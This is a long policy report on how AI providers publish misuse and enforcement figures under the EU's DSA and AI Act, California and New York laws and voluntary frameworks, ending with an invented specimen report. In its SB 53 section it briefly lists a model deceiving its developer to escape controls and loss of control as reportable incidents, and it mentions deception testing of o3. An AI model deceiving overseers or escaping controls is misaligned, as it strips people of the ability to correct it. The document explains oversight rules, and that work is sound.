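OpenAI publishes its counts in spreadsheets and explains them in a cover letter. The only result in the letter is that OpenAI received no orders from EU member states in 2025. Microsoft reported 31 orders to act against illegal content on its Bing search engine in one reporting period, and took a median of nine hours to resolve them. More than half of the orders came from Belgium and concerned prohibited products.

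European authorities may have made requests to OpenAI that its reported zero doesn't include. The DSA section covers only formal orders under two articles of the law, and OpenAI refers readers to its separate reports on government requests for user data.

The letter defines some terms in ways that readers of the spreadsheets alone would not expect. OpenAI records warnings as suspensions of service because the template apparently has no better category for them. If it warned 9,000 users and suspended 1,000, the file would show 10,000 suspensions. One piece of content can also lead to several actions, such as taking down a custom GPT and closing its maker's account.

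OpenAI sorts notices by what the person complained about, even when its reviewers found a different violation or none. A rise in scam notices would therefore mean that more people alleged scams, not necessarily that reviewers found more of them.

OpenAI's published response times can mislead for broad categories, because it takes the median of the subcategories' medians regardless of how many notices each contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of two hours, and the only other one has three notices with a median of 200 hours. The published median would be 101 hours, even if nearly everyone got a decision much sooner.

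In its 2024 report, OpenAI classed all its own-initiative moderation as enforcement of its terms, including its removal of child sexual abuse material, so a reader looking for illegal content that OpenAI had found on its own initiative would have concluded that there was none. The 2024 report also starts on February 17 and includes an invitation-only forum, while the 2025 report covers a full year and includes Sora, so growth between the two partly reflects a longer period and a different set of products.

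The text of the 2024 report says that a new version of OpenAI's moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier balances precision and recall across all thresholds. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.60 to 0.85, but a user can't work out from either how often OpenAI wrongly removes a custom GPT at the threshold it uses. OpenAI adds that human reviewers usually confirm violations that can lead to an account's termination, and that experts check the reviewers' work, but the text gives no error rate for this human review either.

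Anthropic's first report covers May to December 2025. Its overview says that the template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". This is fair, since the template assumes a service full of posts that a company can take down. The report includes both Anthropic's own detection and web addresses that its outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions. A total that added blocked addresses to closed accounts would mean very little.

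Dividing Anthropic's EU figures by the worldwide ban totals in its half-yearly reports would also not give Europe's share. The EU report covers eight months and only some features, while the worldwide totals each cover six months and all breaches of Anthropic's rules.

Counts of notices mean little unless companies act on the notices. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in September 2025 in which the campaign group used OpenAI's reporting form to submit harmful ChatGPT answers, such as advice on extreme dieting. Twenty reports are a small sample, but 19 failures to respond are hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI may have a legal defence, because the DSA's notice procedure concerns information that users supply, which arguably excludes a chatbot's answers. If those answers are excluded, the official count of notices omits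 the kind of content that chatbot users are most likely to complain about.

### ChatGPT becomes a "very large" search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, the first time it had applied the DSA's strictest rules to an AI chatbot. OpenAI's user count had passed 45 million eleven months earlier. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the category previously contained only Google Search and Bing and that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply.

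Designation requires OpenAI to publish moderation reports twice a year instead of once, and to include details about its moderators, including their qualifications and languages. These details could help explain differences between languages in how well OpenAI enforces its rules. The first report to include them is due by the end of February 2027, six months after designation.

OpenAI must also assess the risks that its service creates for matters such as elections, children and mental health, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It must publish both the risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report. If the first audit takes a full year from the compliance date, the public may not see either document until early 2028. Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data to study these risks.

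It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT all this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the user count behind the designation leaves out people who only chat. They suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI has to assess. That seems the better reading, because the same model writes both search and chat answers and a user can move from one to the other within a conversation. Under a narrow reading, OpenAI would assess the risks of web search but not of most conversations in which people talk about suicide or violence.

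EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* notes that the DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. At the same pace, a fine against OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

### Incident reports under the AI Act

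The EU's AI Act regulates the model itself, whether people use it through a chatbot or an API. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

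A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

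| Incident | First report within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a company to show that it follows the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

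Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release, using sources such as user feedback, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws. They must give the AI Office a report on each model that includes a description of how people have used it and are expected to use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Code for not specifying what a company should say about its own staff's use of a model. The Code is equally unspecific about customers' use, so a provider could probably satisfy the requirement with a few paragraphs on coding and office work, without a figure for misuse.

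Most of this information goes to the regulator. The Code asks companies to publish summaries of their safety documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Act does not require the AI Office to publish a count of incidents.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but for models already on the market by then, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

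What companies report will depend largely on how they interpret "indirectly". Suppose a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge happened in France, and the killer had discussed violence with a chatbot months earlier. If the conversations had helped with the planning, the provider would have a strong reason to report within ten days. If the model had refused every request, the provider could reasonably conclude that the model hadn't led to the deaths, even indirectly, and the AI Office might then learn about the account from the news. A company that reported every death with some link to its chatbot would look much more dangerous than one that reported only the clearest cases.

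### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

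The law defines these incidents narrowly:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

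SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve something like expert help with weapons of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Tumbler Ridge, with eight dead and about 25 injured, would fall well short of this definition, as would nearly everything behind Anthropic's 11.4 million bans. A year with no reports under SB 53 could therefore still include a large amount of ordinary misuse.

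Large developers must also send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that it occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

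The US law closest to requiring an operational metric is California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Customer service bots are exempt. General assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify because a minority of people use them as companions. Anthropic's transparency page links to a protocol for responding to suicidal users, which SB 243 requires operators to publish, but Anthropic doesn't say there whether it considers Claude a companion chatbot.

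From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The law sets no fixed fine, but people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

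Like a count of bans, this number will rise when detection improves. It will also rise if a chatbot refers the same person more often. A careless operator that refers nobody would report zero. Each operator's description of how it detects suicidal thoughts could help readers interpret the number, if it is specific enough to show when the method changed.

The federal government has tried to limit state laws like these. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws, including any that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order doesn't itself cancel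 any state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court decision.

### How far X Corp. v. Bonta reaches

The First Amendment protects people and companies from the government forcing them to speak, as well as from censorship. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a California law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to send the attorney general two reports a year. The reports had to state whether and how a company defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to give the number of posts the company had flagged in each category and describe what it had done about them.

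The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment and ordered the lower court to block them. In a February 2025 settlement, California conceded the point and agreed not to enforce them.

States have some freedom to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech, such as the ingredients on a label. But the court decided that the reports weren't commercial speech, because they didn't advertise anything or propose a sale, and they required a company to reveal its opinions on politically divisive questions, such as whether a particular kind of post is hateful. The court therefore applied its strictest test, which a law passes only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. AB 587 failed because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways, for example by asking whether a company moderates a category without making it define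 the category.

The court blocked the requirement to report statistics along with the requirement to report definitions, so putting a disclosure into numbers doesn't make it legally safe. A company that reports 40,000 removals for disinformation reveals something about what it considers disinformation. The EU's template would probably face the same legal problem if California copied it, because it sorts moderation into categories that include harm to civic discourse and elections.

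A total for all banned accounts reveals much less about a company's opinions, as does a count of appeals or of referrals to a crisis line. Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act look even safer from legal challenge, because they concern deaths, stolen weights and loss of control, and companies send them to a regulator in confidence. Governments have long required airlines and drug companies to report accidents, and courts have not treated those reports as forced political speech.

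There is also a reasonable argument against this view, because a public report on banned accounts doesn't advertise anything either. A court could again refuse to treat it as commercial speech, even if the numbers are routine. A federal judge in California did roughly this in December 2024 in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a challenge to a different law on social media. The judge blocked a requirement to publish the number of children using a service, even though this is a neutral figure, and saw no reason why publishing it would reduce the harm that the law was meant to address.

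Courts elsewhere have been more accepting of such reporting requirements. In 2022, the federal appeals court that covers Texas upheld a state law requiring platforms to publish twice-yearly counts of their moderation decisions and appeals. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment in 2024, but the dispute before it was about other parts of the law. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp.* doesn't bind courts in New York.

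SB 243 is probably the most vulnerable to a legal challenge of the AI laws here, because California will publish the figures. It is still easier to defend than AB 587, because hardly anyone disputes what a referral to a crisis line is, and the state can argue that the counts help it prevent suicides. That argument would be stronger if the counts better measured how well chatbots treat people in crisis.

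### The Hiroshima framework

Voluntary reporting avoids the constitutional problem. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a framework under which companies publish answers to a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Companies can choose whether to take part, and they face no penalty for a poor answer.

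OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly describes the company's policies, and some of its answers are a single word. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI replied "yes". It named the "frequency of flagged outputs" as a metric it uses but didn't give the frequency. The OECD is piloting a second version of the framework, which would be more useful if it included a request for the frequency.

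### The duties compared

The table uses the penalties in the laws as enacted. "Large" US developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSA, general rules | Online intermediaries, except small firms | Orders, notices, moderation, complaints and automation, depending on the service | Public | Yearly | 6% of worldwide turnover |
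| DSA, very large services | Designated services, including ChatGPT | The same, plus moderation staff, risk assessments and audits | Public and regulators | Moderation twice a year, the rest yearly | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and reports on each model | Mainly the AI Office | 2 to 15 days for a first incident report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
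| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents; large developers also report on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Yearly from July 2027 | Private lawsuits for losses or $1,000 per violation |
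| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Hiroshima framework | Volunteers | Answers about risk management | Public | None in law | None |

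## How much do companies publish, and can outsiders check it?

The law lets companies decide whether to publish most operational metrics. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared what 13 companies chose to publish about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as Claude or Gemini. The index covers topics from a model's training data to its effects after release.

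### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use and consequences. A company gets one point for each disclosure that meets the indicator's definition.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote their own reports. The index team compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then reply, and scores rose afterwards by an average of 9.7 points. A low score can therefore partly reflect how little effort a company put into answering.

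The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, but growing secrecy does not explain the whole fall. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. The mix of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM, which helps to run the index, reports on its website (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) that DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each in their first year. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, roughly halving the fall.

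Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%.

### What companies disclosed about use and enforcement

Three groups of indicators are most relevant to operational metrics. The table converts the percentages Wan and colleagues published for each group into points.

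| Company | Usage data (of 5) | Usage policy (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Writer | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Amazon | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Midjourney | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 3 | 0 |

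Companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 69% for usage policy. The policy score is high partly because every company got two points for stating who may use its model and for what, which is much easier than publishing how often people break those rules.

Stanford CRFM also publishes the scores for each indicator. The next table compares Anthropic and OpenAI on the five indicators closest to the metrics in this report, using Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

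| Indicator | What earns the point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of usage | Monthly queries for each main channel, to one significant figure | No | No |
| Geographic statistics | A meaningful breakdown by country, even if incomplete | Yes | No |
| Enforcement process | How the company detects, reviews and responds to violations | Yes | No |
| Enforcement frequency | Statistics on violations or on actions taken | Yes | No |
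| Misuse incidents | A policy on how to report misuse, how fast the company responds and when it publishes | No | No |

The group scores also show how other companies did on some of these indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI scored zero on usage data, so none of them earned a point for the amount of usage or for geographic statistics. Meta's only two usage-policy points were the ones every company received, so it got none for its enforcement process or enforcement statistics. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI had no qualifying policy on misuse incidents, whereas IBM did.

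Writer got a perfect score for usage data, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. A scoring rule probably explains this. On several indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. IBM and Writer, which sell mostly to businesses, both said they lack key information about how their customers use the models, which is honest but doesn't show how much people use them.

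The scoring has similar quirks elsewhere. A company can earn the point for enforcement frequency by reporting that it doesn't enforce its policy. OpenAI earned its only point for usage data with its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish threat reports, but they scored zero on misuse incidents because the indicator requires a policy on when to publish. A company with such a policy would have scored higher even if it had published no cases.

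The index also doesn't test whether a disclosure is true. Anthropic earned its point for enforcement frequency by publishing totals for the first half of 2025, including the 690,000 bans. It would have earned the same point if the real number of bans had been 69,000 or 6.9 million, and a detailed breakdown by type of violation would have earned nothing extra. The index is good evidence of which subjects companies avoid, but not of which company's figures are most trustworthy.

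### Since December 2025

The December 2025 edition is the latest, and some of its scores are out of date. In 2025, OpenAI left the questions on geography and enforcement statistics blank, and answered the separate question on enforcement with one sentence about the model refusing to generate images. It has since published country rankings for ChatGPT and a description of how its staff review violations, so it would probably now earn at least two more of the five points. Anthropic has continued its half-yearly series on bans. Neither company has started publishing the number of monthly queries by channel.

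A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), graded nine companies on safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades can't be used to update the transparency scores, because a company could have good safeguards without publishing figures about them.

### Ways to check a figure

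Suppose a provider reports one million bans in six months. An outsider might doubt that the number matches the provider's records, that the bans were justified, or that the provider banned most of the people it should have. No single method can check all three.

| Method | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An auditor reruns the query on company data | Whether the total follows from the records and the stated definition | Whether the bans were justified |
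| Reviewers re-examine a random sample of decisions | The share of bans that were mistaken | How many violations went unnoticed |
| Testers plant known cases | Whether the system catches them and leaves harmless users alone | How common real misuse is |
| Researchers request data under EU law | Claims about risks in the largest services, using internal data | Anything about services below the size threshold |
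| Users donate their conversations | What the model actually told these people | Rates among all users, or the provider's hidden flags |
| Employees blow the whistle | Misleading definitions or concealed problems they know about | The routine accuracy of every figure |

Rerunning the query can reveal problems. The auditor might find that the million bans affected only 900,000 accounts, because the provider banned, restored and re-banned 100,000 of them. The auditor could also calculate figures that the provider left out, such as the number of active accounts. The accountants who checked Meta's prevalence figures did this kind of work.

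An auditor who sees only the database can't easily tell if half of the bans were left out, so the audit also needs a way to check whether the records are complete. One option is to combine the audit with planted cases. If testers know that the provider banned 40 of their accounts, the auditor can look for those 40 bans in the database. Finding all of them would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of comparable bans are missing.

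For a random re-review, the auditor has to draw the sample, because a provider choosing its own cases could pick easy ones. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, so an auditor reviewing January's bans in September might find the decisions but not the conversations behind them. Drawing a few cases every week and preserving the evidence would solve this. A sample of 1,000 bans is large enough to estimate the overall error rate, but estimating the rates for 20 separate types of violation would require a sample for each type.

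Outsiders can plant test cases without the company's help, but they take a legal risk because most useful tests involve asking for something the usage policy prohibits. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but Stanford CRFM notes that this promise excludes model testing and content issues. OpenAI's reward programme for security flaws excludes jailbreaks, and the index team found it unclear whether the company's legal protection covers them.

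Terms of service can also restrict ordinary benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions that could affect outside testing at six of nine providers. Cohere prohibits benchmarking explicitly, while Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have broader clauses about competing products that might cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. An academic would probably get more sympathy than a competitor, but researchers still have reason to be careful when a company can close the accounts they depend on. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

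The EU's rules for "very large" services will give vetted researchers a more formal way to request internal data about ChatGPT. In principle, they could check a claim about self-harm or elections against OpenAI's own records. But they have to be studying risks to the EU, and OpenAI can object if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Researchers can't use these rules to request data about Claude, because its EU audience is below the threshold.

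Outsiders can collect donated conversations without the provider's cooperation, because users can export their own chats. These conversations are well suited to checking whether a model refused a dangerous request or gave someone in distress a crisis line number, but they are a poor way to check how common such cases are. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a sample of 1,000 typical users would be expected to include only one or two such people in a given week. Donors also wouldn't be typical users, since people are unlikely to donate their most private conversations and criminals are unlikely to donate anything.

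Whistleblowers can reveal things that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about, such as a change in definition that made a number look better. The public learned from press reports, not from any metric, that OpenAI's staff had disagreed about referring the Tumbler Ridge user to the police. But a single employee may see only part of the process, and a claim without documents is hard to confirm.

Company whistleblowing policies differ in what they cover. The Anthropic process described in the index lets staff anonymously report breaches of its policy on catastrophic risks, and a wrong ban count wouldn't clearly be one. OpenAI's policy covers safety, legal and ethical concerns more generally, and says employees may go to agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee would probably have a stronger case over a figure given to investors, such as Anthropic's estimate of revenue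 from customers who broke its rules, than over a number on a transparency page.

To check ban figures, I would start by auditing the query that counts bans and re-reviewing a random sample of them. Together, these would show whether the total is right and roughly how many bans were mistakes. Planted cases are more useful for judging detection, which neither method measures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

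In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

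OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

A right to publish is less useful if the company can remove the best evidence. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of material they can't see, though this is still a lot better than relying on Anthropic alone.

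METR's assessment covered the pace of research, so it doesn't confirm any count of bans, appeals or users. Earlier work by two of the evaluators also dealt with models rather than enforcement. When OpenAI released o3, METR tested the model's autonomous abilities and Apollo tested it for deception, according to Stanford CRFM. The involvement of these evaluators doesn't amount to an audit of either company's transparency page unless their agreed scope includes one.

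Adding such an audit might take little work. People with employee-like access could rerun a ban count and draw a random sample of appeals, though they would need reviewers who know the usage policy and permission to read private conversations. Redactions should also be less of a problem, since the total number of bans would hardly help a competitor train a better model.

### Why a metric needs a version

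Even an audited figure can mislead if readers don't know which system it describes. Suppose a provider's model gives 10 harmful replies per 100,000 from January to April. In May the provider replaces it with a version that gives 40, and keeps the old name. If traffic is steady, the report for the first half of the year will show an average of 20, and the report for the second half will show 40. The rate quadrupled in May and then stayed level, but readers would think it had doubled after June.

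Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study of silent updates shows how hard it would be for outsiders to discover this. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects the system's behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. They scored nine providers on 29 questions about versions, change logs, safety tests and related matters, using public documents and ordinary API access. They also looked at archived pages from up to a year earlier and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence.

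The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The individual results are more useful than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
| --- | --- |
| Gives its models dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
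| Names the exact version it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they reach is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the only provider that names the exact version it tested. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

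Chatbots are harder to track than APIs. None of the seven providers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version was answering its users. Eight of the nine providers publish a change log, but the logs cover new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only two providers flag changes that affect safety.

The same model name can refer to different versions over time. DeepSeek, for example, made ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months. The same model can also behave differently on another company's cloud. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a combined block rate for the two would depend on how traffic was split between them.

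Only one person did the study's scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measured what companies document, not how their models changed, so a low score doesn't prove that a provider made silent updates.

Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so someone who records the hash can later confirm that the files are identical. A provider could label its failure rates better by attaching a similar identifier, and an embedded evaluator could check that the logs behind each rate carry it.

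Knowing the model version isn't enough to interpret every metric. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, the number of blocks probably fell sharply, although the model stayed the same. Bans are even harder to assign to a version, because one account may use several models before the provider closes it. For these figures, readers need a dated log of changes to the classifiers, usage policy and review process. Abraham and Bucknall propose something similar, in which providers would disclose any change to a component such as a classifier or the model's standing instructions within a fixed period. If providers published such a log next to their half-yearly totals, readers could see whether a jump in blocks or bans began on the day the provider changed its system.

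## What would a useful report contain, and what would publishing it cost?

A log of changes would make today's figures easier to interpret but wouldn't supply the figures companies leave out. Researchers have been proposing fuller reports since at least 2023.

### The proposals

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked AI companies to publish four things about each kind of harmful output:

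- how the company defines and detects it
- how often it occurred during the period
- how the company enforces its rules, if the output broke them, and how well this works
- which safeguards the company uses to prevent it, and how well they work.

A count of bans would cover only a small part of this. The essay also discusses harms that involve no misuse, such as wrong legal advice that a user relies on, or an app that turns an ordinary selfie into a sexualised image. Enforcement figures leave out these harms because the user broke no rule.

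Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such reports were feasible because a company would need to analyse only a small sample of conversations. Software could pick out the ones about medicine, for example, and an expert could judge whether the advice was wrong. This would save a lot of reading, but the estimate would leave out any medical conversation the software missed.

Stanford CRFM's first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published later that year, found that none of the ten developers it assessed reported how much people used its main model or which regions the model affected.

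*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a template based on the index's 100 indicators. Its main addition was to have outsiders choose the questions. Social media companies mostly choose their own, so they can report on the subjects where they look good. The template also asks every company the same questions and tells companies to explain their methods, such as how they avoid counting one user twice. A company that won't answer a question should keep the field in its report and say why, so that readers can see what is missing.

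Bommasani and colleagues then compared the template with six government schemes as they stood in February 2024, including the EU's AI Act, the G7 code of conduct and a US executive order. Together, the schemes covered 43 of the 100 indicators. None covered usage by region, how companies enforced their usage policies, how they justified enforcement actions or whether users could appeal.

In the 2025 edition of the index, Wan and colleagues replaced the indicators on appeals and on reasons for enforcement with others, including one for enforcement statistics. No indicator now specifically covers appeals.

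Cloud companies and app developers often know things that a model's maker doesn't, so one provider's report can't cover everything. For this reason, Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments collect data on use and incidents from along the supply chain. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote about models that companies use internally, but their way of dividing information between the public and trusted outsiders would also work for misuse data.

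### Five tests for a metric

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which rules on disclosing training data can fail. The required information may not serve the rule's purpose, it may go unchecked, or it may be accurate and still change nothing. For example, California requires developers to state whether their training data contains personal information, but this doesn't help people find out whether a developer used data about them.

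The same problems can affect figures on misuse. A useful metric should pass five tests:

- It answers a stated question. "How likely is an innocent user to lose an account?" requires an estimate of mistaken bans, and the total number of bans can't answer it.
- Its definition and denominator stay fixed, or the company reports both the old and new versions when they change.
- It comes with an estimate of error, both from sampling and from wrong decisions.
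- Readers can compare it over time and between companies.
- Someone outside the company can check it.

Anthropic's total of 11.4 million bans, which has no denominator or error rate, fails most of these tests.

The membership site Patreon clearly defines what it counts. Patreon (2026) reported 3,165 account removals in 2025 and explained that its totals count each action once. Its table of policy areas can count an action more than once, because a case reported as both harassment and hate speech may appear in both rows. Readers therefore know not to add up the rows.

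Patreon's published definitions also let readers find a small flaw in its figures that they couldn't otherwise detect. Patreon counts only actions on reports that users or its systems submitted and its staff resolved in the same calendar year. If it keeps this rule, an action on a report submitted on December 30 and resolved on January 3 won't appear in either year's figures. Patreon handled about 883,000 reports in 2025, so if each one took a week to resolve, the figures would omit about 17,000 at the end of the year, which probably doesn't matter much.

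Patreon also reviewed 45% more creators in 2025 than in 2024. It attributes the increase partly to wider detection but doesn't estimate how much. A better report would include the figures needed to work this out.

### A specimen report

The report below is for an invented chatbot provider, Example AI, and all its numbers are made up. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals and cover only sampling error.

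| Measure | Previous half-year | This half-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active accounts (at least one message sent) | 20 million | 24 million |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Flagged conversations | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Flagged conversations that a second check confirmed as violations | 600,000 | 1.08 million |
| Accounts warned | 120,000 | 216,000 |
| Accounts suspended | 20,000 | 36,000 |
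| Accounts banned for harmful use | 60,000 | 108,000 |
| Accounts banned over location, age or duplicate accounts | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals against bans for harmful use | 3,000 | 5,400 |
| Successful appeals | 300 | 540 |
| Mistakes in a random sample of 2,000 bans for harmful use | 80, or 4% (3.1–4.9%) | 120, or 6% (5.0–7.0%) |
| Violations in a random sample of 100,000 conversations | 150, or 0.15% (0.13–0.17%) | 150, or 0.15% (0.13–0.17%) |
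| Sampled violations that the system had flagged | 60, or 40% (32–48%) | 90, or 60% (52–68%) |
| Sampled violations where the model gave the prohibited help | 54, or 36% (28–44%) | 45, or 30% (23–37%) |
| Weapons development in the same sample | None (below 0.003%) | None (below 0.003%) |
| Referrals to police | 40 | 65 |

The provider counts each account it warns, suspends or bans for harmful use once, under the most serious action taken. Reviewers label the random sample of conversations without knowing which ones the system flagged.

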